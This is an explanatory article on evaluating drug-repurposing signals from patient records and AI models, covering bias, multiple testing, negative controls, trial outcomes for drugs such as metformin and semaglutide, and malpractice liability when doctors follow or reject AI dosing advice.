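The calculation assumes that useless drugs pass only by chance, so few would pass in both databases. Suppose instead that 50 of the 990 useless drugs mostly go to healthier people in both databases, and that each has an 80% chance of passing in each database.

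| | Signals in the first database | Signals in both |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that help | 8 | 6.4 |
| Useless drugs flagged by chance | 47 | 2.4 |
| Useless drugs flagged because of the shared bias | 40 | 32 |
| Share of signals that are real | 8% | 16% |

After signals are replicated across two databases, about five false ones now remain for every real one. Replication doesn't remove a bias that both databases share, and adding data from more patients of the same kind only makes the false signals more consistent.

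In the cancer screen, 16 drugs were linked with longer survival in the Mayo Clinic records, including nine of the 22 from Vanderbilt. A random selection of 16 from the 146 drugs would have included only about 2.4 of those 22, so chance is a poor explanation for most of the nine matches. But the replication is still hard to interpret because the team deliberately used the same design at both hospitals, so immortal time and healthy-user bias could have produced similar lists.

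Wu and colleagues also looked for support in cancer trials. Nine of the 22 Vanderbilt signals (41%) were for drugs that had already been tested against cancer in a trial, compared with 27% of all 146 drugs. The difference was statistically significant, but having been tested means only that researchers thought a drug was promising, not that it worked. Celecoxib, the most studied of the drugs, was on the Vanderbilt list but not the Mayo list.

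Disagreement between databases can be more informative than agreement. Escitalopram did not qualify as an Alzheimer's candidate because it looked protective in the Florida data and harmful in the insurance claims. Albuterol, an asthma drug, had hazard ratios of 1.09 in the Florida data and 0.72 in the claims. When Zang and colleagues adjusted for a shorter list of characteristics, chosen partly from medical knowledge, the ratios became 0.85 and 0.75, and albuterol would have joined the five candidates. Whether a drug qualifies can therefore depend on which characteristics analysts adjust for, and reasonable analysts would choose differently.

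Analysts can also reduce chance findings with a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Zang and colleagues counted 312 tests across the two databases, so they required a p-value below 0.00016. In the example with 1,000 drugs, this correction would remove almost all the chance findings, but the tests would then detect only about one of the 10 helpful drugs.

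Wu and colleagues used a more lenient rule because they did not want to miss possible treatments. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every drug up to the last rank k at which

p ≤ 0.1 × k/146.

With 30 drugs accepted, p-values as high as about 0.02 could qualify, compared with 0.0003 under the Bonferroni correction.

Another approach is to analyse related results together. *Systematically exploring repurposing effects of antihypertensives* describes a screen of blood pressure drugs against 262 outcomes. It uses hierarchical models, which draw on all the results to estimate each effect and typically pull extreme estimates towards the average. This reduces the risk of acting on an extreme result that arose by chance, but it may also shrink the estimate of a rare, real effect.

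### Adding biology to the records

Evidence about how a drug works might help separate real effects from bias if patient records alone cannot. In *Advancing efficacy prediction for electronic health records based emulated trials*, Zong, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 17 drugs that other researchers had already tried for heart failure in late-stage randomised trials. Seven had helped and ten had not, so the team could check their predictions against known results.

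They first emulated a trial of each drug in the records of about 59,000 Mayo Clinic patients with heart failure. The outcomes were results on 11 blood tests related to the disease, rather than deaths. One of the tests was BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain. They asked whether patients who took the drug alongside standard treatment were more likely to have a normal result than those on standard treatment alone.

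The team measured accuracy as the probability that the method would rank a randomly chosen helpful drug above a randomly chosen unhelpful one. Guessing would score 50%. The emulated trials averaged 55.5%, or about 39 of the 70 possible pairs ranked correctly.

They then added a model that uses a drug's chemical structure, protein sequences and databases of known biological links to predict which proteins the drug acts on. The combined score factored in how many of 25 genes linked to heart failure the drug was predicted to affect. Accuracy rose to 83.3%, or about 58 of the 70 pairs.

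Both averages are probably too favourable, because for each blood test they use the group of patients in which the method performed best. With an untested drug, analysts would not know which group to choose. The biological databases may also contain clues to the answers, because they include known links between drugs and diseases, and the method for selecting genes gives weight to the amount of published research. A drug that had succeeded in a heart failure trial might therefore have more relevant links in the databases. A drug without support in the literature would have fewer, so the model could perform worse on the drugs for which it would be most useful.

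Zong and colleagues say that 17 drugs are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the poor result for the emulated trials alone is a reason for caution about acting on a signal from patient records. Other emulated trials may do better, because these used blood tests as an imperfect substitute for the original trials' outcomes, and doctors order blood tests at irregular times, often because a patient seems worse.

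### Drugs that should have no effect

Most screens have no completed trials to check against, but analysts can run the same method on negative controls, where the right answer is no effect. The vasopressin study described earlier used two negative controls. With dozens, analysts can estimate the method's typical error.

*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* offers ingrown nails as an example of a control outcome in a comparison of dabigatran and warfarin, two drugs that prevent blood clots. If people on one drug have more ingrown nails, the two groups probably differ in some way that the analysis missed. Jackson and colleagues used hospital admissions for injuries in the same way in their research on flu vaccines.

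Other studies use drugs as controls. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* examines whether certain antibiotics damage the body's largest artery. The researchers repeated their analysis with 38 drugs that have no known effect on the artery, including vitamin C and an acne cream.

Empirical calibration uses the results for the negative controls to correct the p-value of the drug of interest. An ordinary p-value assumes that the estimate for a useless drug would differ from no effect only by chance. Calibration replaces this assumption with the spread of estimates that the method actually gave for useless drugs. In a common version,

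z = (b − m) / √(s² + v²),

where b is the logarithm of the drug's hazard ratio, v is its standard error, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the systematic error, estimated from the negative controls.

Suppose a screen finds a hazard ratio of 0.80 for a drug, with a standard error of 0.08 on the logarithmic scale. The usual p-value is about 0.005, which looks convincing. But suppose also that the negative controls have a typical hazard ratio of 0.90, with s equal to 0.10. Then

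z = (−0.223 + 0.105) / √(0.10² + 0.08²) = −0.92,

which gives a p-value of about 0.36. The method makes useless drugs look protective so often that 0.80 is unremarkable.

*A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* credits the calibration method to Schuemie and colleagues. In 2014 they estimated that at least 54% of published findings on drug effects with p-values below 0.05 would lose statistical significance after calibration. They based the estimate on an automated search of the literature and on negative controls for three study designs, so it is only a rough guide to any particular screen. Losing significance doesn't prove that an effect is false, because calibration also widens the uncertainty around real effects.

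The correction depends on how well the negative controls are chosen. An acne cream could reveal that people who often see doctors have better outcomes, but not a bias specific to escitalopram, such as doctors prescribing it for early symptoms of dementia. Some controls may also have real effects that nobody has noticed. Fixing the list in advance helps keep analysts from dropping controls that make their method look bad. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a 2026 guidance paper, includes a checklist for deciding beforehand what result would indicate unmeasured confounding.

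The cancer and coronary screens did not use negative controls. Zang and colleagues list them as future work, so their results do not show how often a vitamin or a skin cream would have appeared to prevent Alzheimer's disease in the same two databases.

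## What happened when drug signals were tested

A drug signal becomes more or less believable when researchers test it with a method that doesn't share its weaknesses, such as a randomised trial or a laboratory experiment. Few signals have had either kind of test, and the results have varied widely.

### Metformin and cancer

Metformin is usually the first drug doctors prescribe for type 2 diabetes. By 2014, several studies had linked it to longer survival in people who had both diabetes and cancer. *Validating drug repurposing signals using electronic health records* (Xu, Aldrich and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same link in 32,415 cancer patients at Vanderbilt and 79,258 at the Mayo Clinic. The table gives the hazard ratio for death in metformin users with diabetes, adjusted for recorded factors such as age, weight, smoking and type of cancer.

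| Comparison group | Vanderbilt | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes on other tablets | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| People with diabetes on insulin only | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| People without diabetes | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that metformin improved survival, and suggested that it might also help cancer patients without diabetes.

The MA.32 trial was already testing that idea in breast cancer. It randomly assigned 3,649 patients without diabetes to five years of metformin or placebo, on top of standard treatment (Goodwin, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Metformin vs Placebo on Invasive Disease–Free Survival*). The main analysis covered the 2,533 patients whose tumours had hormone receptors. The hazard ratio for a recurrence, a new cancer or death was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.21). For death alone it was 1.10 (0.86 to 1.41), so even the most favourable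 value in that interval represents a smaller benefit than any figure in the table. In 2025, the STAMPEDE trial also found no clear survival benefit from metformin in 1,874 men with metastatic prostate cancer and no diabetes (hazard ratio 0.91, interval 0.80 to 1.03).

Goodwin and colleagues name two kinds of bias that could have distorted the results of the earlier studies. One arises from how doctors choose treatments, since they tend to prescribe metformin to people with less severe diabetes. The other is survival bias, which includes the immortal time described in the previous section.

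Immortal time probably better explains the results of Xu and colleagues. Milder diabetes could explain why metformin users outlived people on insulin, but not why they outlived people without diabetes. The study's design could explain both. Follow-up began at the cancer diagnosis, but patients counted as metformin users if the drug appeared in their records at any time in the next five years. Anyone who started metformin late therefore had to survive until then to count as a user, while people without diabetes had no such immortal time. Patients who switched to metformin from another tablet also counted as metformin users from the start, which removed long survivors from the comparison group.

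Xu and colleagues acknowledge that immortal time bias may have affected their results. The published figures don't show by how much, and the bias would be smaller for patients who were already taking metformin at diagnosis. The Mayo Clinic analysis used the same design, so it had the same problem.

MA.32 does not show whether metformin helps people who have both diabetes and cancer, since it excluded them. It also produced a signal among 620 patients whose tumours had high levels of the protein HER2, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.54 (0.30 to 0.98). An earlier study had given the investigators a reason to look at this group, but the difference between these patients and the rest was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Goodwin and colleagues say the finding needs replication.

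### Preventing dementia and treating it

Records have also linked several drugs to a lower risk of dementia. One of the most striking signals was for sildenafil, the drug in Viagra. In 2021, Fang and colleagues used a network of genes and drug targets to pick it as a candidate treatment for Alzheimer's disease, then checked the insurance claims of about 7 million Americans. People who took sildenafil were diagnosed with Alzheimer's at 0.31 times the rate of people who did not. Such a large effect is hard to believe, and men who seek treatment for erectile dysfunction may be healthier and more active than men who don't.

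Later studies compared more similar patients. In 2022, Desai and colleagues compared Medicare patients who took sildenafil or a similar drug for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs with patients who took a different class of drug for the same disease. The hazard ratio for dementia was 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43). In 2024, Adesuyan and colleagues studied 269,725 British men with erectile dysfunction and found a hazard ratio for Alzheimer's of 0.82 (0.72 to 0.93) in those who received such a drug. The two results are compatible, since 0.82 lies well inside the first interval, but both intervals exclude the earlier estimate of 0.31. A small benefit remains possible, although men who get a prescription may still differ from men who do not.

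It is unclear whether metformin raises or lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Epic Research's *Metformin associated with decreased risk of chronic disease beyond diabetes*, an analysis by a company that sells record systems, found that people with diabetes were 17% less likely to receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis if they took the drug. But in 2012, Imfeld and colleagues found in British records that long-term users had 1.71 times the odds of Alzheimer's (1.12 to 2.60). The Diabetes Prevention Program randomly assigned people to metformin, placebo or a lifestyle programme, and tested the memory and thinking of 2,280 of them years later. The metformin group did no better than the placebo group, but most participants were too young for the tests to reveal much about dementia in old age.

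The evidence is stronger for GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide and liraglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and lower blood sugar and weight. In 2024, a team at Case Western Reserve University used the records of about a million Americans with type 2 diabetes to emulate clinical trials. Over three years, people who started semaglutide were diagnosed with Alzheimer's at 0.33 times the rate of those who started insulin and 0.59 times the rate of those who started an older GLP-1 drug. Doctors tend to give insulin to sicker patients, which probably explains part of the apparent advantage over insulin.

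In 2025, Tang and colleagues found in Florida records that GLP-1 drugs and SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys remove sugar, were both associated with a lower risk of dementia than other diabetes drugs (hazard ratios 0.67 and 0.57). Randomised trials supported this finding only for GLP-1 drugs. Seminer and colleagues pooled trials of diabetes drugs in the same year and found that the odds of dementia were 0.55 times as high with GLP-1 drugs as with the control treatment (0.35 to 0.86), but 1.20 times as high with SGLT2 inhibitors (0.67 to 2.17). The GLP-1 result depends on few cases. In three of the GLP-1 trials, which Nørgaard and colleagues had pooled in 2022, only 47 of 15,820 participants developed dementia.

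The EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials, which reported in late 2025, tested semaglutide tablets in people who already had Alzheimer's disease. All had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and tests had confirmed a build-up of amyloid, a protein characteristic of the disease. The main outcome was the change over two years on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale on which higher scores mean worse memory and daily functioning. *GLP-1 receptor agonists as potential disease-modifying agents in Parkinson’s and Alzheimer’s disease* gives these results:

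| | EVOKE | EVOKE+ |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,855 | 1,953 |
| Worsening with semaglutide (points) | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Worsening with placebo (points) | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Difference (95% interval) | −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) | 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38) |

The intervals are consistent with semaglutide slowing decline by at most about 15% in EVOKE (0.35/2.3) and 8% in EVOKE+ (0.17/2.1). The trials tested whether promising records and a plausible mechanism are together enough to expect a benefit in patients with symptoms. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* points out that no computer ranking had proposed semaglutide, so the trials did not test one.

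Mecca (2026), in *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development*, notes that the EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials drew on observations of fewer new cases of dementia. The trials, however, tested people who already had Alzheimer's. A drug could prevent a disease without helping once it is established, just as lowering blood pressure prevents strokes but does not repair the damage from one. The records and diabetes trials also counted dementia from any cause, including damaged blood vessels, whereas everyone in EVOKE had Alzheimer's and only 54 people in EVOKE+ also had disease of the brain's small vessels.

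Still, the trials count against part of the prevention signal. Alzheimer's develops in the brain for a decade or more before symptoms appear, so people diagnosed within three years of starting semaglutide almost certainly had the disease when they started. To reduce those diagnoses by 40% or more, the drug would have to slow existing disease considerably, at a stage just before the one EVOKE studied. The trials make that hard to believe, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of taking the drug for 15 years from age 55.

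Another explanation for the failure is that semaglutide barely enters the brain. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* cites a measurement in which its concentration in spinal fluid was less than 0.1% of that in blood. A related drug might do better, although *GLP‐1 receptor agonists, metabolic syndrome, and Alzheimer's disease* reports that a trial of liraglutide also missed its main outcome. But if semaglutide cannot reach the brain, its apparent protection of the patients in the records is also harder to explain, unless it works indirectly, for example by keeping blood vessels healthy.

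*Semaglutide in cognitive dysfunction* argues for studying the drug as prevention. Such a trial would need to be very large. The number of dementia cases required is roughly

D = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²,

where HR is the hazard ratio that investigators hope to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. For a hazard ratio of 0.8, D is about 630. If 5% of the placebo group and 4% of the treated group developed dementia during the trial, it would need about 14,000 participants. Trials of this size are possible for cheap drugs. The American PREVENTABLE trial planned to assign 20,000 people aged 75 or over to atorvastatin or placebo, with survival free of dementia and disability as its main outcome. Atorvastatin was one of the five candidates in the Alzheimer's screen by Zang and colleagues, though that screen concerned people who already had mild cognitive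 impairment.

### Two harmful combinations

Researchers can also screen for harm from pairs of drugs, which trials seldom test together. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Nobody counts how many people took the same drugs without trouble, so the reports can suggest a danger but not measure its size.

*Detecting drug interactions from adverse-event reports* (2011) describes a search of adverse-event reports for signs of disturbed blood sugar, which found an unexpected signal for the antidepressant paroxetine taken with pravastatin, a statin. The researchers then checked the hospital records of 239 patients who had taken both. According to Drug Topics' *Data mining uncovers hyperglycemic drug-drug interaction between paroxetine and pravastatin*, blood glucose rose by an average of 48 mg/dL (2.7 mmol/L) in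 patients whose glucose was already high. This compares each patient's glucose before and after taking the two drugs together, so other changes over time could have contributed to the rise, for example if a doctor added a statin just as a patient's diabetes was getting worse.

A test in mice removes that explanation, because the researchers decide which animals get the drugs. In preliminary tests, the combination raised fasting glucose by about 50 mg/dL. To show that the drugs interact, such an experiment also needs groups that receive each drug alone. The interaction is

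I = both − pravastatin − paroxetine + neither,

where each term is the average glucose in one group. If the averages were 180, 145, 135 and 130 (invented numbers), the combination would raise glucose by 50, but only 30 of that would come from the interaction. Pravastatin's own effect can be substantial in mice. *Reduced expression of pyruvate kinase in kidney proximal tubule cells* reports that it raised glucose by 39% after two weeks, though not significantly after four.

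The effect in mice makes the signal more plausible, but mice process drugs differently from people. A later review of 2,149 primary care patients in California found no significant difference in glucose between people on this pair and people on other combinations of a statin and a similar antidepressant. Only 65 of its observations came from people on the pair, so it could have missed a modest effect. In Psychiatric News, Russ Altman, one of the original researchers, advised patients not to change their medicines themselves and said that the clinical significance had not been demonstrated, and the later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

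The case against combining ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, with lansoprazole, a heartburn drug, has more support. The concern is that together they may lengthen the QT interval, the time on a heart tracing from the start of a beat's electrical signal until the heart has reset. A long QT interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (2016) describes how a Columbia University team found the signal by searching 1.8 million side-effect reports and then examining heart tracings from hospital records. On average, the corrected interval was 12 milliseconds longer in men who took both drugs than in men who took only one, and 9 milliseconds longer in women. Other heartburn drugs of the same type did not show this effect.

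The team then tested the two drugs on cells and found that they blocked hERG, a channel that helps heart cells reset by letting potassium out. A fine electrode can measure this current. The experiment supplies a mechanism, and patients' health cannot have affected the result. But it doesn't show whether patients have enough of both drugs in their heart tissue to cause harm, or how often a slightly longer QT interval leads to a dangerous rhythm. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science*, Dan Roden, an outside cardiologist, considered the evidence too weak for doctors to advise all patients to avoid the combination.

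Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) then studied patient outcomes in *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*. They compared 3,747 people at 13 Ontario hospitals who received lansoprazole during ceftriaxone treatment with 27,405 at the same hospitals who received a similar heartburn drug.

| | Lansoprazole | Other heartburn drug | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
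| Dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.7 points |
| Died in hospital | 19.9% | 10.1% | 7.4 points |

The difference in deaths seems too large for the proposed mechanism. Even if every extra cardiac event had been fatal, that would explain only 1.7 of the 7.4 percentage points. Some cardiac events may have gone unrecorded, but it seems more likely that the lansoprazole patients were frailer in ways the adjustment missed. Before adjustment, they were more than twice as likely to come from a care home and four times as likely to have inhaled food or fluid into their lungs. Lansoprazole comes as a tablet that dissolves in the mouth, so doctors may choose it for people who cannot swallow well.

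The same frailty could explain some of the cardiac events, since nearly all were cardiac arrests, which have many causes. After adjustment, the lansoprazole group had 2.2 times the risk of these events. If frailty caused the 5.7 percentage points of unexplained deaths, it raised the risk of death by a factor of about 1.5. If it raised the risk of cardiac arrest by the same factor, lansoprazole would still have about 1.5 times the risk of the other drugs. Repeating the comparison in patients on a different antibiotic would be a useful check. If lansoprazole looked just as dangerous in those patients, the interaction with ceftriaxone could not be the reason.

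Bai and colleagues advise doctors to stop lansoprazole during ceftriaxone treatment or replace it with a similar drug. This advice is sensible even if the true risk is uncertain, because the alternatives work about as well and the change hardly burdens the patient. Starting a new drug because of a signal would require much stronger evidence, since the patient would face its side effects.

### How often careful emulation agrees with trials

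The metformin study did not carefully emulate a trial, so its failure does not show how far to trust studies that do. RCT-DUPLICATE, which emulated 32 randomised trials using US insurance claims, is a fairer test. In its main results, published in 2023, the correlation between the trials' estimates and the emulations' was 0.82. In 24 of the 32 pairs, the trial and the emulation agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect.

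Results agreed much more closely when the claims data could closely reproduce the trial. For the 16 trials with the closest emulations, the correlation was 0.93 and conclusions about statistical significance matched in 15. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53 and conclusions matched in nine. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the contrast.

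*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* examines why some pairs disagreed. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record individual drugs. Others made patients stop a medicine that doctors would normally have continued. Still others tested drugs that take a long time to work, which patients in ordinary practice often stop taking early. If a drug prevented dementia only after five years of use and most people stopped within two, an emulation could find no benefit even with perfect adjustment for patients' health. A trial in which people kept taking the drug would find a benefit. Both results would be correct, because the trial would measure the effect of continued use and the emulation would measure the effect of the drug as people ordinarily take it.

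The project's results are probably better than a mass screen could achieve. The team chose trials whose patients, treatments and main outcome it could identify in claims data, and each drug had already seemed promising enough for somebody to fund a trial. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* reviews 106 pairs of trials and emulations from a wider range of studies, but more than half concern heart disease or cancer, and the most common outcomes are deaths and major cardiovascular events. Records usually date a death or heart attack accurately, whereas a dementia diagnosis may come years after the first symptoms. The review also excluded 446 papers that emulated hypothetical trials, because there were no real results to compare with theirs.

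Observational studies can also agree well with trials on average but be very wrong about individual drugs. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews that compared the two kinds of study. The typical difference was small, with a median ratio of 0.92 between their estimates. But in 17.6% of comparisons, the estimates differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. The average therefore offers only limited reassurance to a clinician considering a signal about one drug.

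### One patient with Castleman disease

Some AI systems find new uses for drugs without analysing patient records. Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease*, used one that scores how likely each approved drug is to treat each disease. It works from a knowledge graph, which is a network of published facts. One link might connect a drug to the protein it blocks, and another might connect that protein to a disease. The system learns which patterns of links tend to connect drugs to the diseases they treat.

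This kind of Castleman disease is a rare disorder in which the immune system releases large amounts of inflammatory proteins and organs can fail. The only approved treatment, which blocks the protein IL-6, works in fewer than half of patients. The model ranked drugs that block IL-6 highest, followed by adalimumab, an arthritis drug that blocks another inflammatory protein, TNF.

Laboratory work also pointed to TNF. When the researchers stimulated one type of immune cell, 43% of the cells from patients produced TNF, compared with 17% of those from healthy people. This shows that TNF is more active in the disease, but the increase could be a consequence of the inflammation rather than a cause. Blocking TNF in a patient tests this more directly.

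The patient had relapsed after many treatments and was preparing for hospice care. After his doctors added adalimumab, his blood tests and organ function recovered within 60 days. When the team published the case, he had been in remission for 22 months, his longest remission since diagnosis. His repeated relapses make a chance recovery seem unlikely, though not impossible. He also continued several of his earlier drugs, so it is unclear from this case whether adalimumab would have worked alone.

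A single success also cannot show how often the drug works, because it is statistically compatible with a response rate as low as 2.5%. Doctors also rarely write up failed attempts. If 20 doctors each tried a useless drug in a patient who had a 5% chance of recovering anyway, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 64%. Stopping and restarting adalimumab could have strengthened the evidence, but it would have been reckless in a man who had nearly died.

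Confounding by indication cannot have produced the model's ranking, because the model used no patient records. But like the biological model that Zong and colleagues used for heart failure, it may favour extensively studied drugs such as adalimumab. The published biology also gave doctors a reason to expect a benefit, and they could examine that reason for themselves. A statistical association in patient records would not have given them one. Global Genes reports that Every Cure, a non-profit that looks for new uses of existing drugs, is preparing for clinical trials of adalimumab in the disease.

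## Liability and regulation

The man with Castleman disease had relapsed after many other drugs when his doctors gave him adalimumab, but most unsupported recommendations concern patients who could have had a standard treatment. If the unusual treatment harms such a patient, the doctor may have to justify it in court. Before software that gives such advice reaches doctors, regulators must decide whether a developer may sell it without first showing them evidence that it works.

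### A fivefold dose

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused an injury. Courts have traditionally judged the standard by what other doctors do, although some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to doctors who get advice from AI.

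Their hypothetical patient has ovarian cancer. The standard dose of one of her drugs, bevacizumab, is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but an AI system might recommend 75 mg. Suppose that one of the two doses is right for her and the other would injure her. The doctor's position under current US law is then as follows:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | If the advice was right | If the advice was wrong |
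|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg (standard) | Follows it | No injury | Injury, no liability |
| 15 mg (standard) | Gives 75 mg | Injury and liability | No injury |
| 75 mg (non-standard) | Follows it | No injury | Injury and liability |
| 75 mg (non-standard) | Gives 15 mg | Injury, no liability | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight outcomes. In both, a 75 mg dose injured the patient, and the doctor is liable regardless of what the AI recommended. A doctor who gives 15 mg is not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended a higher dose for this patient.

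Liability rules can set the doctor's legal interest against the patient's. In a hypothetical case, a system recommends a high dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If doctors always follow the recommendation, 20 patients are harmed and all of them have a claim, whereas if doctors always give the standard dose, 80 are harmed and none has a claim.

A cautious doctor would therefore follow the AI when it agrees with standard care and ignore it otherwise. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues, who call AI used this way a "confirmatory tool". It could still catch a mistake, such as a doctor about to enter the wrong dose. But a system trained to find better doses than the usual ones can help only when it changes what the doctor does, and in those cases the law gives the doctor a reason to ignore it.

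Price and colleagues expected the law to change as AI became part of ordinary care. HealthExec reports that they expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) took a similar view of the law at the time, under which a doctor who relied on AI in good faith could still be liable if the resulting care was substandard.

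The bevacizumab case is unusually clear because 75 mg is plainly not the standard dose. Many of the recommendations in earlier sections are harder to classify. For example, an expert witness could honestly defend starting vasopressin as early as the learned rule typically does, because that is within current American practice. The legal risk probably depends more on how far a treatment departs from what other doctors do than on whether a study supports that exact dose. By that measure, prescribing omeprazole to treat cancer would be much harder to defend than starting vasopressin early.

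### Why a doctor might prefer not to ask

In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh use a mathematical model to study the earlier decision of whether to consult the AI at all. In the model, a doctor chooses between a standard and a non-standard treatment, is unsure which is better for the patient, and cares about income and liability as well as the patient's health. The AI's answer is informative but sometimes wrong. Either side can use it as evidence in court, so the doctor's liability increases if they ignore advice to give the standard treatment and decreases somewhat if they follow advice to give the non-standard one.

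The model predicts that doctors will use AI for easy cases and sometimes avoid it for hard ones. When a doctor is almost sure which treatment is right, the AI will probably recommend the same one, so consulting it carries little legal risk and may bring in a fee. When the doctor is unsure, the AI is more likely to recommend a different treatment from the one the doctor chooses, and to leave a record of the disagreement. Greater accuracy can make doctors more reluctant to consult the AI, because a doctor who is convinced that a patient needs a non-standard treatment faces more legal risk from a contrary recommendation if the system is known to be reliable.

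Some people propose making the AI's answer the standard of care, which would reverse the last two rows of the table. A doctor who gave 75 mg on the AI's advice would not be liable for any harm, but one who gave 15 mg against it would be. Dai and Singh find that this would reduce underuse of AI for some patients and increase underuse for others, so neither rule is always better.

A more basic problem with the proposal is that it would protect doctors who follow unsupported recommendations even when the evidence for the system comes from a retrospective evaluation that a harmful policy could also pass. It would also penalise some doctors for using their own judgement, which is the main safeguard against a dangerous dose. The proposal makes more sense for systems that have done well in trials against ordinary care.

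### What mock jurors think

Price and colleagues inferred from existing legal principles how courts would treat these cases. In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably, and jurors may not reason as those principles suggest. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021).

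Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug or 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. For a 60-kilogram patient, these doses equal 15 and 75 mg per kilogram. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

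Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new US participants, German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. The table shows the average ratings. (The published article gives one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

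| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

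In 2020, the standard dose scored 1.22 points lower when the AI had advised against it (first two rows), so participants did not consider only whether the care was standard. The non-standard dose also scored 1.22 points lower without the AI's support. When the AI's support was the same, the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than the non-standard dose. Participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's advice than to medical custom, whereas the legal analysis gives no weight to the AI's advice.

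The second and third rows show the two choices open to a doctor who receives unusual advice. In 2020, following the advice scored slightly higher than rejecting it (5.09 versus 4.55), even though following it meant giving five times the standard dose. Standard care protected doctors from liability much less when a machine had recommended something else. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using such systems and may even encourage them to.

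The later US results show a much weaker version of the same pattern. The AI's support added 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the earlier figure, and the difference between following and rejecting unusual advice was no longer statistically significant. People may have become less impressed by AI. The wording had also changed, and the new participants had to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, which may have made them more careful.

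Tacconelli and colleagues describe following and rejecting non-standard advice as statistically equivalent in all three groups. Their equivalence test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points on this scale. This margin is generous, given that the standard dose had an advantage of only 0.29 points among the US participants. Among the German physicians, the 90% confidence interval for the effect of following the advice ran from −0.12 to 0.67 points, so a moderate preference for following it remains possible.

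### How far the ratings apply to a trial

Participants were probably more sympathetic to unusual advice than a real jury would be. In the story, the hospital used the system routinely, and participants in the 2020 experiment also read that it had all the relevant regulatory approvals. The AI Clinician and the vasopressin system have only been research tools, and a lawyer for an injured patient would tell the jury that.

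The participants also heard no expert witnesses. At a real trial, an oncologist could testify that a fivefold dose of chemotherapy is extremely dangerous, and a statistician could explain that the system had learned from only a few patients given that dose. Another expert might defend the system just as forcefully. Tobia and colleagues leave open whether jurors tend to believe one side more than the other.

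Hindsight may explain part of the AI's apparent influence. Every patient in the story came to harm, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected correct advice, and participants may have blamed the doctor for that. Jurors in some real cases would also see that the advice was correct, but in others it would be unclear whether the AI's dose would have prevented the injury.

The ratings also do not show how likely a doctor is to lose a lawsuit, because jurors deliberate as a group and many cases settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. A treatment that makes injury much more likely may also raise a doctor's overall risk of liability, even if the chance of being found liable after any one injury is low. All the results come from one cancer case and may not apply to decisions doctors must make within minutes, such as raising a vasopressor dose.

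Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors' views of a doctor's liability depended on how AI fitted into the doctor's work. The experiment concerned radiology, where AI helps to read scans, so it is only indirect evidence about dosing.

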